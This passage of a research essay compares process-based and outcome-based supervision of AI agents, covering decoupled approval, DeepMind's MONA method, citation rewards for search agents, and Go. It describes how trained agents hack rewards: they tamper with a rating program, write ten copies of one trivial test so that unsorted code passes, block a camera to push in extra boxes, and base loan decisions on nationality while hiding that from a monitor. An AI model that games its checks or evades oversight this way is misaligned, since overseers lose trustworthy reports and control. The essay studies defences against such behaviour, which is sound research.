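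Suppose an agent is equally likely to read a study's methods or to alter the rating program so that it adds 1 to the next score. The judge rates reading the methods 0.8 and altering the program 0.1.

| Step the judge rates | Judge's rating | Recorded score if the agent has just taken this step | Average recorded score if the agent takes a separately drawn step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the study's methods | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
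| Alter the rating program | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

If the judge rates the step the agent has just taken, altering the program scores higher than reading. With separate draws, the agent alters the program half the time, whichever step the judge is rating. Both scores rise by 0.5 on average, so reading still scores 0.7 higher. Adding the same average amount to both does not change the expected update, so training favours reading.

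In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did their task well. The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts every score equally, so it would not cover an agent that raised only the scores for tampering. It also assumes a judge who can foresee an action's long-term consequences. Experiments with MONA, a later method that rewards approved steps and ignores their consequences, test a related idea.

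The tampering argument does not depend on labels that judge whether a step is valid. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues define approval so that it accounts for long-term consequences, so a judge may only be forecasting success. Outcomes could in principle supply the same ranking of actions, provided the policy's actions cannot influence the label. Scoring rollouts against an answer key that the policy cannot alter meets this condition, but using scores from users whom the assistant has already influenced does not.

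### Pressure to tune the parts together

Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings. For example, a search component first trained on examples of good searches might come to favour studies that lead to well-rated reviews. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole have already replaced more structured ones.

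Ought replies that a process-based system could protect itself by having one component reject any change that made another component's role unclear. A reader of the proposal asked why maintainers under pressure to raise the final measure would keep such a component. The reader thought the savings from reuse were a better protection, since developers can use one general vision network in many robots instead of training each robot's software from scratch. Another reply in the discussion was that maintainers have their own reason to care how a system works, because one tuned to a single measure may fail in unfamiliar conditions. These incentives may preserve some separate components, but the spread of outcome rewards in training reasoning models since 2022 suggests that the pressure to raise the final measure is strong.

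Another reader doubted that large modular systems are easier to oversee. Someone who knows what a trained system was optimized for, and in which environment, may predict its failures better than someone reading thousands of lines of human-written code for the same job can predict that code's failures. Developers can also search automatically for inputs that make the trained system fail. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better.

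That advice helps only where somebody can measure the outcome, so it does not solve the iron problem, where the concern about size still applies. If a review takes 20 independent judgements and each is right 98% of the time, all 20 are right in only 67% of reviews. Even when all 20 are right, the search may have missed an important study. Step supervision may also exclude good methods that experts do not recognize, as in Go, where expert judgement of moves can conflict with winning.

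### Search agents rewarded for supported claims

Developers usually train search agents on hard questions with short answers, rewarding only the answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for supporting the answer with evidence. They had a language model break each question into factual statements about people, places or things that the agent has to identify. A statement counts if the agent names the people, places or things in it, the pages the agent cites fully support it, and a chain of supported statements connects it to the agent's answer. Another language model judges whether these conditions are met.

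A right answer scores 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many of its statements count compared with the best attempt at the same question. A wrong answer scores 0, no matter how good its sources are.

The table gives average accuracy on four tests for agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The agents could use twice as much text in these tests as in training. The last column covers questions that all the larger agents solved, with an average of 10.1 statements per question.

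| Training | Right answers, 4B | Right answers, 30B | Statements that count, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 30.3% | 37.6% | 4.5 |
| Then rewarding answers | 28.7% | 37.0% | 4.0 |
| Then rewarding answers and support | 36.6% | 43.0% | 5.2 |

Checking the answers would not reveal the difference in the last column, because every agent answered those questions correctly. The agent trained on answers alone had learned to guess from a few clues without checking the others. Rewarding support also improved accuracy, probably because an agent that checks more clues catches more of its wrong guesses.

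Two variations on the smaller agent show how such a reward can go wrong. When the researchers dropped the requirement that statements connect to the answer, the agent collected facts that were true of something unrelated, and accuracy fell to 31.9%. When they also rewarded support in attempts with wrong answers, accuracy fell to 27.1%, below the result of rewarding answers alone. Literature reviews have no answer key that could restrict the reward to right answers, so training on them risks a similar failure. The larger agent's open-ended research reports did improve, scoring 42.0 compared with 39.3 after training on answers alone, though a language model graded them.

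*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a citation reward for such open-ended reports. A language model rates whether the cited passage supports each statement fully, partially or not at all, and these ratings form part of the reward. This can discourage unsupported claims, but a badly biased trial can still fully support a statement. Ought's process checks for bias separately.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) graded six research agents, including OpenAI's and Google's, on the claims they made throughout their work. Depending on the agent, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything it had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source, although the agent had retrieved a document that supported the claim. The researchers chose their 100 tasks to provoke such errors, so these rates are not typical. An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (2025), found citation accuracy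 between 40% and 80% across systems.

A claim with the wrong citation resembles a false positive in mathematics. The claim may be true, so it would pass a check of the report's conclusions, but a reader who follows the citation cannot confirm it.

### Judges who approve what merely looks sound

Supervising steps helps only if the judge can tell a sound step from one that merely looks sound. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with arguments whose errors experts had annotated. The arguments cover mathematics, science, medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. The table shows how often human checkers with relevant expertise and the best of five models found the same error as the experts.

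| Material | Best model | Human checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to medical questions | 66% | 34% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 72% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 61% | 60% |
| The same, with a right conclusion but faulty reasoning | 24% | 26% |

These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A language model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, which adds some uncertainty. No model was best in every field. OpenAI's o3-mini led in medicine but found 46% of the errors in legal arguments, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 82%.

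Clinicians who checked the medical answers recognized only 44% of the flawed ones as flawed, while o3-mini recognized 78%. The researchers chose questions that an earlier model often got wrong. Doctors also disagreed about the right answers, so some apparent misses may reflect differences of opinion. Either way, one clinician's approval would be weak evidence that such an answer was sound.

The last row is the closest to a literature review. One program in the collection should print the heights of the three tallest mountains, but it skips a mountain that is as tall as the one before. An argument that the program fails because it sorts the heights wrongly would reach the right verdict for a false reason. Recchia and colleagues found such arguments harder to fault than arguments with wrong conclusions. Someone judging the iron review can't spot an error by comparing its conclusion with a known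 answer. Experts also often disagree about these flaws, as the low human score shows, so the models may have found some real errors that did not match the annotation.

Short steps may be easier to judge than whole answers. A panel of three clinicians flagged 90% of the flawed sentences about surgery, while individual clinicians caught 44% of flawed medical answers. But the material was different, and the researchers had removed surgery sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed.

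Another reply is to help judges with AI tools, as Ought proposes. In an earlier experiment that Recchia and colleagues describe, people who saw critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws in summaries. But this help depends on how well the model finds flaws. When an argument about a program reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, even the best model identified the annotated flaw only about a quarter of the time.

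## MONA, which rewards approved steps and ignores their consequences

An agent that works in several steps can use an early step to make later rewards easier to earn, and a judge who rates the steps one at a time may find nothing wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a training method that removes the reward for such plans even when nobody can detect them. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is short-sighted because each step earns credit only for its own reward, but the judge, called the overseer, rewards steps that seem likely to help later.

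MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. It does not address single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

### How far ahead training looks

Let s be the current state, a the action and r(s, a) its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

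r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, E averages over what may happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training keeps only the first term, r(s, a). On its own, this would discourage any step that pays off later, such as searching for papers before writing a review. MONA therefore adds an approval term and favours the action that maximizes

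rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In practice, one score can cover both.

An agent can learn to plan ahead under either method. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from optimization and foresight that comes from the reward. Optimization can find any plan that earns high reward, including plans nobody understands. Foresight from the reward covers only plans whose value the overseer predicted.

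The paper also proves that MONA can do better than imitation. If the approval equals the reward an expert would earn after the action, the resulting agent earns at least as much as the expert, so it is optimal if the expert is. But both results measure success by the reward the designers wrote down. If that reward favours a hack, an optimal expert would use the hack, and approval based on that expert would teach it to the agent.

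### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the agent's training.

Under ordinary training, an action influences every later state, and each of those states influences a reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the reward and approval for the current action count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the state its action immediately produces.

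The proof depends on the causal diagram having no arrow from later states to the overseer's approval. If the overseer waited to see an action's results before approving it, later states would influence the approval. The action could then affect its own reward through those states, and the agent would again have an incentive to control them.

Even when the overseer doesn't wait, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater expect good consequences. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, and an agent might pursue a reward hack for some other reason.

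### Approval that does not wait for results

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require approval that does not depend on observed consequences. This rules out rollout labels, for which they cite Math-Shepherd as an example. The blog post likewise excludes step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes". The overseer may use almost any other evidence, including the agent's own explanation, a language model's assessment or a research project on the likely effects.

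The researchers list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Which hacks it could reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task after this action | Only those the overseer would plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Only those whose usefulness the overseer can see |
| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but does not explain |
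| Finishes the task personally and looks at the result | Those the overseer can be led to complete unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | All those that ordinary training rewards |

The first two depend on the overseer's judgement, while the last three are forms of rollout.

Approval in this sense forecasts how useful an action will be, so it is closer to a measure of success probability than of validity. A good forecast and a rollout label would agree on most actions. They differ when an action succeeds for a reason the overseer cannot see, so the agent gets no reward for setting up a hidden hack.

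More accurate forecasts can therefore make approval less safe. Traders in a prediction market might notice that an action sets up a hack and forecast a high score without explaining why. A perfect forecast of the measured reward would favour the same actions as a rollout label. The overseer's understanding limits what the label rewards, and outcomes can't supply that limit here.

In the discussion of the post, one of MONA's authors allows a small exception. When an agent operates a computer, the overseer could see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seems safe and would prevent simple mistakes.

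### Writing tests, then writing the code

The researchers first tried MONA on short programming problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved each problem in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote the code. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Because the model was already good at such problems, they prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

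Each step had its own reward:

- For the tests, a fixed language model gave each one 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The average counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code.
- For the code, the reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character.

The researchers also made small adjustments for formatting and the number of tests. Neither reward depended on whether the tests covered the problem, so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks.

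The MONA paper trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA but worse code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests that the agents never saw. The paper plots these scores but does not tabulate them.

One problem asked for code to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, an agent trained in the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Returning the input takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, so the shorter code earned 0.016 more reward under the length penalty. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

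The next table shows the incentive with made-up scores, ignoring the length penalty and counting later rewards in full.

| Tests written in the first step | Reward for the tests | Share the code then passes | Credit for the first step, ordinary training | Credit for the first step, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied, correct tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ten copies of one easy, correct test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

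Ordinary training favours the copies because they make the second reward easier to earn. Under MONA, copies and varied tests earn the same credit, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The model's existing habits presumably determined which it wrote. The researchers confirmed that both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so the MONA agents didn't avoid it merely because they never found it.

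### Blocking a camera on a grid

In a simpler environment, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move, up to a limit of 50 moves. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can use a box to block the camera and then push in both. The second box adds 1 and all 50 moves subtract only 0.5, so blocking the camera always yields more reward if the agent has time to finish.

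To set the approval, the researchers computed how well a perfect agent could do from each position under the reward they intended, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. These values come from outcomes, but the outcomes are scored by the designers' actual preference, which was missing from the agent's ordinary reward.

With this approval, the agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended. Agents that looked further ahead received the same approval but learned to block the camera.

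The researchers also added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer who forecasts badly. With this noise, the short-sighted agent did the intended task less consistently, and the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. An agent given no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent given very noisy approval. This fits the researchers' view that looking only one step ahead provides most of the safety, while approval makes the agent competent.

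They also trained neural networks on the grid, starting some from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the networks that started this way unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour. MONA must therefore change which behaviour is rewarded, as well as which strategies an agent tries.

When agents needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, they could look further ahead without learning to block it. Designers of real systems will not know how many steps a hack takes, so the researchers recommend a cautious estimate.

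### Loan decisions and a forbidden fact

In a third experiment, a language model had to summarize a made-up loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. By design, nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

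Agents trained in the ordinary way scored above that level, and MONA agents scored roughly at it. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores did not change. The monitor almost never flagged either kind of agent.

Farquhar and colleagues then repeated MONA's training with a different source of approval. A frozen model, which training does not change, finished the task from each summary, and its result became that summary's approval. Nationality again influenced the decisions.

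Step labels computed from outcomes lost the oversight benefit here, in the most direct test so far of whether they keep it. The agent still received credit only for its current step, so the change in approval alone brought the problem back. The evidence comes from one artificial task, but it matches what the theorem's diagram would predict once later results feed into the approval.

The researchers compare this arrangement to decoupled approval, in which a judge rates one action while the agent takes another. A rollout can't separate the two actions, because it starts from the action being rated, and everything the frozen model does next may depend on that action. Freezing the model prevents the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still learn what the frozen model responds to.

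### The same labels under two training methods

In the programming and loan experiments, both training methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in how they assigned credit. An author confirms in the comments on the post that the researchers kept the feedback identical, and calls the choice of feedback and the choice of credit partly separate questions. The loan results show that both choices matter.

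| Source of the first step's label | Credit for the first step | Did nationality influence decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | All rewards from that step on | Yes |
| Monitor | Its own reward only | No |
| Result of a frozen model's rollout | Its own reward only | Yes |

Independent step labels therefore did not prevent the problem while the first step was still credited with later rewards. Removing that credit did prevent it, provided that the labels themselves did not depend on later results. So adding step labels to ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid hidden hacks, because it rewards steps that look good and lead to a high final score, and a hidden hack can do both.

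MONA still uses some outcome rewards. The code earned reward for passing tests, and the loan decision earned reward for being right, but neither reward reached the preceding step.

The monitor's label contributed little in one loan experiment. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet the results barely changed. The agent trained in the ordinary way still let nationality influence its decisions without mentioning it openly. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, so summaries that did were rare in training.

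A label that hardly varies between summaries gives a model almost nothing to learn from, whether it is positive or negative. The test-writing label was equally uninformative about the hack because it ignored coverage. The researchers left coverage out on purpose, to represent an overseer who can assess only part of the work. According to the blog post, they tried to build a decent monitor for the loan task, but it almost never found anything to penalize. The language-model experiments are therefore good evidence for restricting credit, but weak evidence about how much a well-informed judge would add. The grid experiment provides more evidence about the judge's contribution, because an agent with exact approval did the intended task more consistently than one with noisy approval.

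### Limits and the cost in performance

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could use the second step to write code that recognized each test and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in some cases, although the final version of the reward penalized long code enough to remove the incentive. They argue that single actions are easier to judge and usually do less damage, so turning a multi-step problem into a single-step one is progress. This argument depends on keeping steps small enough to evaluate, which could severely restrict a very capable agent.

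Looking less far ahead is also not guaranteed to be safer, because each step of a long hack may happen to look best to the overseer. And ordinary training did not always produce a hack for MONA to prevent. An appendix to the MONA paper describes an auction environment in which two agents could have raised their total reward by taking turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but kept returning to ordinary competitive bidding, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive.

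MONA will usually get less measured reward than ordinary training, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot understand, such as the surprising moves that outcome training discovered in Go. The researchers therefore advised in 2025 against using it on the systems of the time, whose reward hacks people could still detect and correct. They think MONA may become necessary when detection fails, or earlier where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

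A reader asked why developers would not let the overseer choose the actions instead. One author replied that real performance rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks, so the agents learned something useful from the feedback. Judging an action can be easier than thinking of it. The programming task is imperfect evidence for this, because the researchers had told the agent, but not the judge, to perform badly.

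### Byrnes on how much such an agent could do

Steven Byrnes criticized the idea behind MONA in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, before the MONA experiments existed. He was responding to a version he had heard from Holden Karnofsky, in which an agent thinks in isolation and then proposes a real-world step. Sometimes an auditor judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses that judgement to adjust only the thinking since the previous step. Byrnes later added a note saying this was the same idea as MONA, and a MONA co-author agreed.

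Byrnes grants that the method solves the problem it addresses. Ordinary training may accidentally reward an agent for small, unnoticed ways of gaining money or influence, and the agent may then use them more. That cycle can't start if training never rewards an action for its real-world consequences.

He doubts that such an agent would be useful. Suppose the agent is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel bolts. To reward this properly, the auditor must recognize it as the useful proposal among perhaps a million that look similar, which could take nearly as much knowledge of the project as the agent has. An auditor without that knowledge will reward proposals that merely sound sensible, and the agent gets no other reward for making the project succeed.

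The auditor also has trouble judging proposals to gather information. In another of his examples, the agent wants to buy a laser safety standard for $225 to settle a doubt about the legal limits. The auditor can't tell whether the agent is really in doubt, so training favours questions that look useful to the auditor over those that would help the agent.

Byrnes calls the resulting loss of performance very large, possibly so large that the agent could do nothing significant. He also thinks the method does not remove a second danger. An agent that spends hours thinking between proposals gets practice at planning, and it may acquire long-term goals that happened to match what was approved during training. In an unfamiliar situation, those goals could lead it to act against its designers, and it might be too late to correct the agent after the first such action.

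The MONA experiments do not settle the disagreement about performance. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the grid task, though longer, was simple enough for the researchers to compute exact approval. Byrnes is concerned with long projects in which the agent knows far more than its auditor. He accepts that MONA may not reduce the performance of weaker systems and may even improve it, which is consistent with its better results on the separate programming tests. He also warns that his argument is about agents whose abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning and planning, and may not apply to language models.

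### A reproduction with learned approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, partially reproduced the grid experiment, using DeepMind's released data to confirm the original contrast for neural networks. Ordinarily trained agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. MONA agents with exact approval never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9% of cases. These figures summarize DeepMind's runs, so they confirm the reported result but are not a test on new runs.

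Heath then replaced the exact approval with learned approval. Two simple classifiers were trained on sample episodes, one to predict whether the agent would do the task as intended and the other to predict whether it would hack. The approval was the difference between their predictions. Training the classifiers required someone to know which episodes counted as hacks, so this approval also relied on a judgement that the measured reward did not contain.

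The best agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. The absence of hacking may only reflect too little training, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent could become competent, or the hack could return. Heath also left experiments with approval computed from rollouts for future work, so the reproduction does not test the frozen-model result from the loan task.

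## Go, where expert judgement of moves conflicts with winning

MONA excludes good strategies that its overseer cannot understand, and the usual example comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Experts can judge single moves by drawing on centuries of recorded play, and a short program can determine the winner. Researchers can therefore ask whether rewarding the moves that experts approve would keep a program from surpassing the experts.

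### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its 37th move in the second game baffled top players. Farquhar and colleagues write that the move first looked like a blunder and that people understood its brilliance only after the game. According to DeepMind's account of the match, reproduced by History of Information, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations and that the move goes against all conventional teaching.

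People can find moves this rare. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated chance of being played, and according to Google DeepMind it helped him win.

AlphaGo had learned from human moves as well as from game results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that one of its neural networks first learned to predict experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself (self-play). Another learned to predict the winner from the board position. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of move 37 during self-play. Its earlier training on human moves evidently did not prevent it from choosing that move.

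An expert labelling the moves of a training game would probably have marked move 37 as a mistake. If the reward had depended mainly on such labels, training would have made AlphaGo less likely to play moves of this kind, even when they won games.

### A program that learned without human games

In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from self-play. Before each move, it explored possible continuations in 1,600 simulations guided by its network. The network then learned to predict the moves that this search explored most and the winner of the finished game. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

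Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human amateur games. They tested both networks on professional games.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Mean squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Higher at first | Higher within 24 hours |

The self-play network was worse than the network trained on human games at predicting professionals' moves, but better at predicting which professional would win. (The result about winners comes from the manuscript's table and contradicts its text.) The comparison on winners is not entirely even, because the researchers gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight when training on human games.

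Disagreeing with professionals did not by itself make a network stronger. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of professional moves and played better than the smaller one.

An expert who approved only the move a professional chose would have rejected about half of the self-play network's preferred moves in this test. A real expert would accept several moves in many positions and so reject fewer.

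Such labels would have helped early in training, when the human-trained network was the stronger player, but could have done harm later. After 47 hours, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was also common among professionals. AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation that professionals had not known. A reward for conventional play would have favoured the earlier sequence.

AlphaGo Master shows that a program that starts from human examples can still surpass human players if game results drive its later training. It used nearly the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said after losing three games to it in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". AlphaGo Zero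 then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The human games may not explain the whole margin, because AlphaGo Master also relied on board features that people had designed.

### When a label limits a policy

Silver and colleagues write that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems trained to replicate it. This argument needs more conditions to apply to step labels. Suppose a familiar move wins 55% of games and an unfamiliar one wins 60%, and the judge approves only the familiar move. The combined score used earlier for 16/64 adds a weight w to the success probability of an approved step, so the familiar move scores 0.55 + w and the unfamiliar one 0.60. The policy learns the better move if w is below 0.05 and the worse move if w is above 0.05.

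A step label limits the policy only if the judge rates a good unfamiliar move below a worse familiar one and the label's weight exceeds the difference in their chances of winning. If the judge approves both moves, the labels do no harm at any weight. But many choices in Go change the chance of winning by only a few percentage points, so even a small weight on a mistaken label can make the policy prefer the worse move.

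A Go expert who calls a move good is usually predicting that it will help to win. Enough games would show whether the prediction is right, so the label is an estimate of something that outcomes can determine. If the label disagrees with the results of those games, the expert is wrong. A teacher who objects to reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes is not making a prediction, so the fact that 1/4 is correct does not refute the objection.

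Human judgement can also guide a search without becoming part of the reward. In the search that AlphaGo Zero used, which chose moves in almost the same way as the original AlphaGo, each possible move has the score

Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability that the network assigns to the move before them. In the original AlphaGo, P came from a network first trained to predict human moves.

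If P is 0.3 for a conventional move and 0.0001 for a strange one, and their Q values are equal, the search first tries the strange move after about 3,000 simulations of the conventional one, since 0.3/3,000 = 0.0001. After that, the strange move's own results can raise its score. The influence of P fades as simulations accumulate, but a label added to the reward keeps its full weight however many games are played.

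A search that stops after 1,600 simulations might never try the strange move. During training, Silver and colleagues replaced a quarter of P with random noise at the start of each search so that AlphaGo Zero could try any move.

The developers of the language model DeepSeek-R1 raised a similar concern in *Nature* in 2025, arguing that human reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. This is a stronger objection to having a policy copy human solutions than to having people mark the solutions it finds, because a judge can approve a step that no person has written. Their case also differs from AlphaGo Zero's, because a language model has already learned from human text before reinforcement learning begins.

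### Being chosen by a judge instead of copying one

Recognizing a good step can be easier than finding one. A policy can therefore do better than a judge by learning which steps the judge approves, but usually not by only imitating the judge. Suppose a professional is considering three replies in a position, with these made-up chances of winning.

| Reply | How often the professional plays it | Chance of winning if the professional plays on | Chance of winning with the best follow-up |
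|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlooked | 10% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Strange | Almost never | 0.42 | 0.65 |

A policy that copies the professional mostly plays the standard reply and wins about half its games. A policy rewarded with accurate forecasts of how the professional would do after each reply learns to play the overlooked reply, which raises the chance of winning to 0.56. A policy gains from the strange reply only if it also learns the right follow-up.

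The same comparison underlies Farquhar and colleagues' proof that a MONA agent can at least match an expert. Let V(s) be the reward that an expert expects from state s, and Q(s, a) the expected reward if the agent takes action a there and the expert then takes over. If approval makes the agent choose the action with the highest Q, then

max Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, expert's action) = V(s),

where the maximum is over all actions. The agent's first action is at least as good as the expert's, and choosing in the same way at every later step cannot undo the gain. The researchers call this one step of improvement over the expert, whereas perfect imitation gives none. They conclude that MONA could produce agents with superhuman abilities.

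They also concede that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. In the example, the strange reply gets an approval of only 0.42, since the professional would not know how to follow it up. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best move.

The overseer could instead predict how well the agent itself would do, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice. The strange reply could then get approval if the agent explained the follow-up and the professional saw why it worked.

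Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, came close to recognizing move 37 in this way. He was puzzled at first, but said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones AlphaGo had already placed. He had spent months watching the program play, so his reaction may reflect what he had learned from it more than what any expert would notice.

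If judges do learn in this way, the improvement can be repeated. AlphaGo Zero's training alternated between using game results to evaluate its current play and improving on that play. If people supplied the approval, they would have to learn from the agent's better moves before they could guide it to even better ones.

### What players learned from the machines

Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, with the choices of KataGo, a program stronger than any person. If KataGo estimated a 52% chance of winning after its own choice and 49% after the professional's, the move's quality was 100 − 3 = 97%.

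Quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained. Adjusted for player and move number, novel moves were 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before the new programs appeared and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

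Players could have produced some of this improvement by memorizing the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had diverged from every earlier sequence of moves by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would no longer help.

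A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* gives better evidence that the programs caused the change than a comparison over time, which cannot prove causation. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones. If the same is true of judges, developers who want labels to improve along with a policy may need to choose judges who are still revising their views.

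The studies measured how well people chose their own moves, but a labeller has to judge someone else's. None of the studies had people judge a program's unfamiliar moves before and after learning from it. Learning to play better probably improves people's judgement of moves, but we don't know by how much.

No human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four, so a human nearly 1,300 points behind would win less than one game in a thousand. The limit set by expert labels would therefore be higher than in 2016 but still well below the best programs.

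### Teaching chess ideas to grandmasters

The Go players chose for themselves what to study. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to find specific ideas that people lacked and to teach people those ideas. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play. The researchers looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that distinguished the lines it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

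The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the rest because the network's activity on human games could account for them about as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

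| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

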